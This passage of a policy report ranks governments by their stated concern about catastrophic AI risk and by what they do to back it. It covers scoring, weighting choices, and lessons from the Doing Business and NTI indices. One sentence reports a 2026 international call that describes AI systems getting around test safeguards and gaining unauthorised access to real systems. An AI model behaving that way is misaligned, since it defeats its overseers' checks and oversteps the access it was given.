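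India's government had already shown similar priorities abroad. It co-organised the 2025 Paris summit, whose signatories called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Prime Minister Narendra Modi said there that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans hold the key to their future. For its own summit in February 2026, India used "impact" in the title instead of the "safety" and "action" of earlier summits, and organised the programme around people, planet and progress. One of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

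Modi's Paris remark is hard to score. If he was dismissing fears about AI, India's persistence score falls to 0, because he outranks the ministers who signed the Seoul statement. If he was telling people to take responsibility for AI, India's earlier warnings still stand.

| Line | Low | High | Reason for the low value | Reason for the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: gravest harm named | 3 | 3 | India signed the Seoul text on models that evade oversight | Its own guidelines list loss of control |
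| S2: authority | 2 | 2 | A minister's signature | A ministry's guidelines |
| S3: persistence | 0 | 2 | Modi may have dismissed the fear in 2025 | India repeated the warning in separate years, but not clearly in the past twelve months |
| B1: duties on developers | 0 | 1 | The voluntary measures mostly concern present harms | The guidelines include loss of control among the risks |
| B2: public capacity | 0 | 1 | The safety institute's known projects concern subjects such as deepfakes and bias | The institute exists and could take on frontier models |
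| B3: cost accepted | 0 | 0 | No spending clearly tied to catastrophic risk | The same |

India scores 5 to 7 on stated concern and 0 to 2 on backing. Its backing scores are the least certain of the three countries', so a scorer should check what Indian ministries have funded or adopted since the summit before relying on them.

### The case for access first

Many governments share India's order of priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first.

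Their argument is worth considering. A few companies, mostly in two countries, build the models that might cause a catastrophe. People elsewhere would suffer from it too, but may get few of the benefits of AI if they can't afford the models or aren't allowed to use them. A country short of doctors and teachers would certainly lose by going without useful AI, while loss of control is a possible harm. Measures against dangerous AI, such as export controls, licences and limits on open-weight models, can also shut out poorer users who had no part in creating the danger.

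The fear of being shut out has a real basis, since the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. SecurityWeek reports that President Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but criticised the nationalist approach. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that South Korea's AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned in August that such controls could return at any time and gave this as a reason to build Korean models.

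People who fear an AI catastrophe can accept much of this argument. Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-wrote a proposal for mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes the proposal's warning that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them must choose between "dependence and weakness". Computing power and trained staff also help with safety, because a government without them can't check a foreign developer's claims about its model.

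The two aims conflict over open-weight models, which are the cheapest form of access and the hardest to take back. Poorer countries may also have the most to lose from misuse, since a hospital system already short of doctors would cope badly with an engineered disease. A government that puts access first may have weighed all this or may not have thought about catastrophe, and we can't tell which from its priorities alone.

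The scoring sheet partly avoids the problem, since India gets a 3 for gravity despite its summit agenda. But a government that speaks only about access gets a 0 or 1. If it has explained why it puts access first, a ranking should include that explanation beside the low score.

### Five more powers

Canada's clearest warning comes from Prime Minister Mark Carney, who signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The call commits its signatories to work on reducing misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

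Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Finland's president, on 21 September. It describes AI systems that got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The next day Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A strict scorer could object that the call does not say people might lose control, and use Singapore's ministerial signature at Seoul instead.

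The United Arab Emirates also joined the September call, through Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, its foreign minister and a deputy prime minister. He isn't the head of government, so the country scores 2 for authority. The gravest danger it has named more explicitly than in the call is models evading human oversight, which appears in the Seoul Ministerial Statement it signed in May 2024.

Saudi Arabia also signed the Seoul statement, so it gets the same scores. But it wasn't among the first signatories of either text in autumn 2026, and its scores depend on one joint statement, which is weak evidence of what Saudi leaders think. A scorer should search their Arabic speeches and strategies before ranking the country.

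Russia signed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts. In November 2023, President Vladimir Putin complained that biased Western models ignored Russian culture, which counts as a present harm. In a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he compared AI with nuclear weapons and predicted that states would agree on rules once they recognised a threat from its uncontrolled development. A generous scorer could count that as a warning about human survival, while a strict one would say that Putin described a threat people might recognise later. These readings are too far apart to support a useful score on S1, though Russian security documents may be clearer.

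| Power | Statement used | S1 | S2 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Carney, Paris Call, November 2026 | 3 | 3 | Clear |
| Singapore | Ministers at Seoul, May 2024, or Wong, September 2026 | 3 | 2 to 3 | Fairly clear |
| United Arab Emirates | Ministers at Seoul, May 2024 | 3 | 2 | One joint text, with some later support |
| Saudi Arabia | Ministers at Seoul, May 2024 | 3 | 2 | Thin |
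| Russia | Putin, February 2024 | Not scored | 3 | Too thin for S1 |

### Strong words at a low price

On gravity and authority, Canada scores the same as China and higher than the United States does under the stricter reading. This ranking is correct as scored, but a reader could easily mistake it for a difference in how much each government would sacrifice to reduce AI risk.

The September call asks for mandatory testing before release, but most of the firms that would have to do the testing are American or Chinese, and neither the United States nor China signed. Finland and Norway, which initiated the call, have no leading frontier developer to burden. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call also created no agency, set no thresholds and bound nobody. As in the earlier Bayes' rule example, signing is weak evidence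 of concern, because an unconcerned government in that position would have signed almost as readily as a worried one.

Signing carries some risk for such governments. It could annoy Washington, which matters to those that rely on American models and to the Gulf states, which want American chips for their data centres. Some of the leaders may be very worried but have no stronger way to show it, because they can't delay a model that nobody in their country is building. Their low scores on costs accepted (B3) therefore reflect a lack of opportunity at least as much as a lack of will.

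France and Canada had slightly more at stake in the Paris Call, since Mistral is based in France and Cohere in Canada. But both companies signed it, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so neither government had to overrule its own industry. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and that the French safety group CeSIA complained the text was too weak.

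Bahrain signed both texts and Japan signed neither, so ranking countries by these signatures would put Bahrain ahead. Yet Japan's government spent the same month drafting penalties for developers.

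## Combining the scores into a ranking

Seven of the powers now have scores on all six lines of the scoring sheet. Many of these scores have a low and a high value because the evidence allows more than one reading. The ranking leaves out Canada, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia, which have scores for gravity and authority at most. Ranking the other seven takes a little arithmetic and several choices, some of which affect who comes first.

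### The seven powers side by side

| Power | S1 | S2 | S3 | Stated concern (of 9) | B1 | B2 | B3 | Backing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 5–7 | 1 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 2–4 |
| China | 3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 7–9 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 2–5 |
| European Union | 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 7–9 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 4–7 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 7–9 | 1 | 2–3 | 1 | 4–5 |
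| Japan | 3 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 7–9 | 1 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 2–4 |
| South Korea | 3 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 7–8 | 2 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 3–6 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 0–2 | 5–7 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 | 0–2 |

Every score in the table is an original judgment, made for this ranking from public evidence. No outside body has endorsed the scores, and no second coder has checked them, so there is no kappa to measure agreement between coders. None of the seven governments has had a chance to reply.

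The totals for stated concern aren't always the sums of the columns, because S2 and S3 have to describe the same statement as S1.

Dividing each total by 9 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

S = (S1 + S2 + S3) / 9

B = (B1 + B2 + B3) / 9

S comes first, because this report ranks governments by how worried they say they are. On the high values, China, the EU, the UK and Japan share first place with 1.00. South Korea is fifth with 0.89, and the United States and India share sixth place with 0.78. On the low values, the United States and India have 0.56 and the other five all have 0.78.

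Ranking by backing gives a different order. The EU leads with 0.44 to 0.78, and India is last with 0 to 0.22. The United States and Japan have the same range, 0.22 to 0.44, although Japan's stated concern is higher.

### Choices that can change the order

A composite index is a single score made by combining several indicators with chosen weights. The standard guide to building one, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a long dispute over whether anyone should. Supporters think a single figure can capture something real and will get policymakers' attention. Opponents would stop at the list of indicators, because they consider any set of weights arbitrary. Zeng and colleagues' November 2026 assessment put each country in one of five tiers on each indicator but did not combine the tiers into an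 overall score.

Anyone who adds the scores has to decide how to scale them. A common method, min-max scaling, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1. The OECD handbook warns that this can widen small differences. Here the midpoints of the S ranges run only from 0.67 to 0.89, and min-max scaling would stretch that gap over the whole scale, so the United States and India would appear to have no concern. Dividing by 9 avoids this, and it means a government's score changes only when its own record does.

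But adding up the levels and dividing by 9 treats every step on the sheet as the same size. Although the levels are in order, nobody has shown that the step from present harms to mass-casualty misuse is as large as the step from misuse to loss of control. Many other rankings have the same weakness.

The most obvious choice is how to weight the scores. The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", even equal ones. In its running example, a United Nations index of technological achievement cut down to 23 countries, South Korea came fifth with equal weights but second when the weights came from experts who had compared the indicators in pairs.

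Overlapping indicators also get more weight than they appear to. On the scoring sheet, money for an AI safety institute can raise both public capacity (B2) and cost accepted (B3), so a government that funds one can get credit twice. The handbook advises against removing such overlaps because of a correlation alone. In an index of electronic business, for example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may still measure different things. B2 and B3 also differ, since B2 measures what a body can do and B3 measures what the government gave up.

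The last choice is whether a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, allows this fully. The handbook compares a country scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one scoring 6 on all four measures. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. In the technology index, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean moved South Korea from fifth place to sixteenth.

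The same can happen with statements and actions. Suppose power X talks gravely about AI but does little, while power Y talks less and does more.

| Power | S | B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.30 | (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60 | √(0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.52 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.55 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.575 | √(0.55 × 0.60) ≈ 0.57 |

Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean moves first place from X to Y on the same evidence. Changing the weights can also reverse their order. With the arithmetic mean, Y ranks above X if S has less than about 46% of the total weight.

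The choice of mean depends on whether strong words should be able to compensate for weak action. The geometric mean allows less compensation, but a zero on either score makes the combined score zero. India has a low value of 0 for backing, so its combined score would be 0 however strongly its prime minister warned about AI risk.

The choice of mean matters less for the real powers than for X and Y. With each score at the midpoint of its range, both means give the same order: the EU, the UK, South Korea, China, Japan, the United States and India. But that order puts South Korea ahead of China and Japan because of its AI law, which is weak evidence of how worried its leaders say they are. A ranking of stated concern should therefore keep S and B in separate columns.

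### Testing the order

The harshest test gives one power its most generous reading and every other power its strictest. With equal weights, either the United States or India could then tie for first place, because its 7 points would match the strict totals of China, the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea. Either could also come last if its own reading were strict and the others' were generous. The other five powers could each finish anywhere from first to fifth. Of the 21 possible pairs, the ten that match one of these five with the United States or India never reverse order, though all ten can end in a tie.

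The next table doubles the weight of one line at a time, which raises the maximum from 9 to 12. It combines scores only when they come from the same reading of a government's statements.

| Weights | China | EU | UK | Japan | South Korea | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (of 9) | 7–9 | 7–9 | 7–9 | 7–9 | 7–8 | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Gravity doubled (of 12) | 10–12 | 10–12 | 10–12 | 10–12 | 10–11 | 7–10 | 8–10 |
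| Authority doubled (of 12) | 8–12 | 9–12 | 10–12 | 9–12 | 9–11 | 7–10 | 7–9 |
| Persistence doubled (of 12) | 8–12 | 9–12 | 8–12 | 8–12 | 8–10 | 6–9 | 5–9 |

When authority counts double, the US scores 10 on a generous reading and ranks above China, which scores 8 on a strict reading. Across all four rows, the EU never falls below India, but every other pair can reverse. The EU and India can still tie, because the EU's weakest reading and India's strongest are both 3, 2 and 2.

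Mixing strict and generous readings like this isn't very reasonable, though. A scorer would have to accept the White House accord as a warning about loss of control while refusing to connect Xi's plain warning with years of Chinese frameworks on the same danger. It is fairer to be equally strict with everyone, which means comparing either the low values in a row or the high values. In all eight comparisons, the United States and India come below the other five, so ten pairs keep their order without a tie.

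The order among the five depends on the weighting and on whether the high or low values are used. On the high values, four of them always tie, with South Korea behind. On the low values, Britain leads and South Korea overtakes China if authority counts double, while the EU leads if persistence counts double.

The powers can also be compared line by line without adding scores, which avoids the problem of unequal steps. One power beats another if it is ahead on more lines than it is behind. This gives the same split between the five and the two, except that on the strict readings India ties with China if the standards committee speaks for China. In that case, India is ahead on authority and China on persistence.

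Leaving out a whole line is a tougher test, and the split only partly holds. Leaving out either gravity or authority allows the United States or India to tie with South Korea at most. Without persistence, the United States gets full marks on the high values, tying with every other country except India. On the low values, the United States ties with China, and India scores higher than both.

So the American position depends heavily on how recent the country's gravest warnings are. If in 2027 the president repeated a warning about loss of control, the highest American total would rise from 7 to 8, equal to South Korea's current total. India's position depends even more on a single judgment about how to read Modi's ambiguous remark in Paris.

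### The ranking, in groups

Because individual places change with the weights, this ranking puts the powers into two groups and lists them alphabetically within each. The last two columns show each power's possible places across the four sets of weights. Tied powers all receive the best place in the tie.

| Group | Power | Stated concern (S) | Backing (B) | Places, everyone judged equally strictly | Places, strict and generous mixed |
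|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | China | 0.78–1.00 | 0.22–0.56 | 1–5 | 1–7 |
| Higher | European Union | 0.78–1.00 | 0.44–0.78 | 1–2 | 1–6 |
| Higher | Japan | 0.78–1.00 | 0.22–0.44 | 1–2 | 1–7 |
| Higher | South Korea | 0.78–0.89 | 0.33–0.67 | 1–5 | 1–7 |
| Higher | United Kingdom | 0.78–1.00 | 0.44–0.56 | 1–2 | 1–7 |
| Lower | India | 0.56–0.78 | 0–0.22 | 6–7 | 1–7 |
| Lower | United States | 0.56–0.78 | 0.22–0.44 | 6–7 | 1–7 |

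The table supports the claim that the American federal government's warnings about AI have been less grave or less persistent than those of China, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. It doesn't support the claim that China is the most worried power, or that Britain is more worried than Japan. It also doesn't show that the lower group is unconcerned, because a score of 0.56 is more than half of the maximum.

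These groups are based on the comparisons that survived the tests. Many indices instead divide countries at round numbers. The AGILE index sets its tiers at 60 and 50 points, so a country with 59.9 could land in a different tier from one with 60.1. The index also shows how little it can take to change first place. China and the United States swapped the top two positions in 2025. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient trend in AI legislation, citing the repeal of President Biden's AI order as an example. The rankings alone would not show readers how much that repeal mattered.

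### Doing Business and the pressure on rankers

Once people pay attention to a ranking, governments have a reason to care about their place in it. Some will improve on what it measures, and others will look for an easier way to move up.

The World Bank's Doing Business report compared countries by how costly their rules made it to run a company. The report had existed for 17 years when the Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) acknowledged reports of irregular changes to the data. The changes affected China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to Khusoko's *World Bank discontinues Ease of Doing Business report* (2021). The 2018 edition originally ranked China 78th, about the same as the year before, with a score of 65.3.

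The World Bank (2021) explained that it had paused the next edition of *Doing Business* after receiving internal reports in June 2020, and then started a series of reviews and audits. It ended the ranking on 16 September 2021, and its board released an outside investigation the same day (World Bank, *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021). The law firm WilmerHale, which conducted the investigation, concluded that the changes to China's 2018 data appeared to come from two kinds of pressure inside the Bank (NorvanReports, *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*). According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), national governments pressured Bank insiders, who in turn pressured the researchers into changing their findings.

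The Bank was poorly placed to resist pressure, because the governments it ranked are also its shareholders. Any AI ranking that depends on a ministry's money, or on an organisation whose members are governments, could face the same problem. A ranker can at least publish every change to a score, with the date and the reason, so that outsiders can see if a country's score changed shortly before release.

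Another complaint came from the Oakland Institute, an American campaign group, which argues that the ranking set off a race to the bottom, in which governments dismantled labour rights and environmental safeguards to attract investors. The institute's *A Landmark Victory* celebrates a campaign win, so it is weak evidence of how many laws changed. But the mechanism is plausible, because if an index rewards fewer rules, a government that wants to rank higher has a reason to remove rules, including useful ones.

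### A nuclear index that lasted

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has ranked countries on nuclear security since 2012. Its index covers measures such as guarding bomb-making material against theft and power stations against sabotage. The NTI (2026) edition came out on 15 September and, like earlier ones, relies on public information about 175 countries and Taiwan.

NTI openly tries to change what governments do. A tool on its website shows each country which actions, such as ratifying a particular treaty, would raise its score and by how many points. This can be good when the action is worth taking, but it also draws attention to whatever earns points. NTI's *Countries Worldwide Take Steps to Improve Nuclear Security* acknowledges that not every improvement will raise a country's score enough to change its ranking.

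Governments advertise good rankings. In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates celebrated coming fourth of 48 countries for protecting nuclear facilities against sabotage. The National (*UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection*, 2026) and Gulf News (*UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking*) both put that result in their headlines, but not the country's 15th place of 154 for supporting global efforts against theft. Its score for security and control measures had risen from 66 to 86 in three years, and the index credited stricter rules on facility protection, cybersecurity and staff vetting. These changes look real, but we can't tell whether the index prompted them or the country would have made them anyway.

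The same doubt applies to the early years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* reports that seven countries, including Ukraine and Mexico, had removed or greatly reduced their weapons-usable material since the index's first edition. NTI's *Global Nuclear Security Gains* adds that China and India contributed for the first time to an international nuclear security fund, and that Japan set up a new regulator. But Japan did that after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which is a much better explanation for the change than Japan's rank in the index.

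NTI claims that its index helped to shape the agenda of the Nuclear Security Summits, a series of leaders' meetings that ended in 2016, and that it still spurs countries to act (NTI's *Scott A. Roecker*). This is NTI's view of its own work, and the index's results since the summits ended suggest that the summits did more than the index. NTI found that the number of countries improving their scores had fallen since 2018 in all three of its rankings, and its *Nuclear Security Conditions are Regressing in Dozens of Countries* (2023) reported the first overall decline. NTI kept publishing the index during this period, so progress should have continued if publication alone had been driving it.

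The index has had the least visible effect on the most powerful countries. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported that the American score fell from 76 to 66 in 2026, the largest drop for any country since the index began. NTI mainly blamed the reduced political independence of the American nuclear regulator. Russia's score fell by seven points to 47. A poor ranking evidently did not stop either government from letting its score fall, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a ranking would change American or Chinese policy on AI. Smaller states with a reputation to build seem more likely to respond.

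### What governments would do with this ranking

A country could easily inflate its score for stated concern. If a head of government who had never mentioned the danger said once that people might lose control of AI, the country would score 3 for gravity, 3 for authority and 1 for persistence. That total of 7 out of 9 would match the low values of the higher group.

Scoring persistence makes the ranking somewhat harder to game, since no government can produce a two-year record overnight. Rankers can also set the closing date before they announce the ranking, and mark any statement made after the first edition, when governments will know what earns points. They should recalculate old scores whenever they change the rules, as NTI did for its 2023 results, so that a change in a country's score reflects a change in the country and not in the method.

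Publishing groups instead of individual ranks also helps, because it gives ministers fewer chances to claim progress from small changes in rank. A country could move from fourth to third only because a scorer read one speech differently.

Backing is harder to improve, and some attempts to improve it would be welcome whatever the motive. A funded institute that already tests models before release could gain a point on B2 by publishing results it now keeps secret. Even if a government did this only to rise in the table, it would give other countries information they could use.
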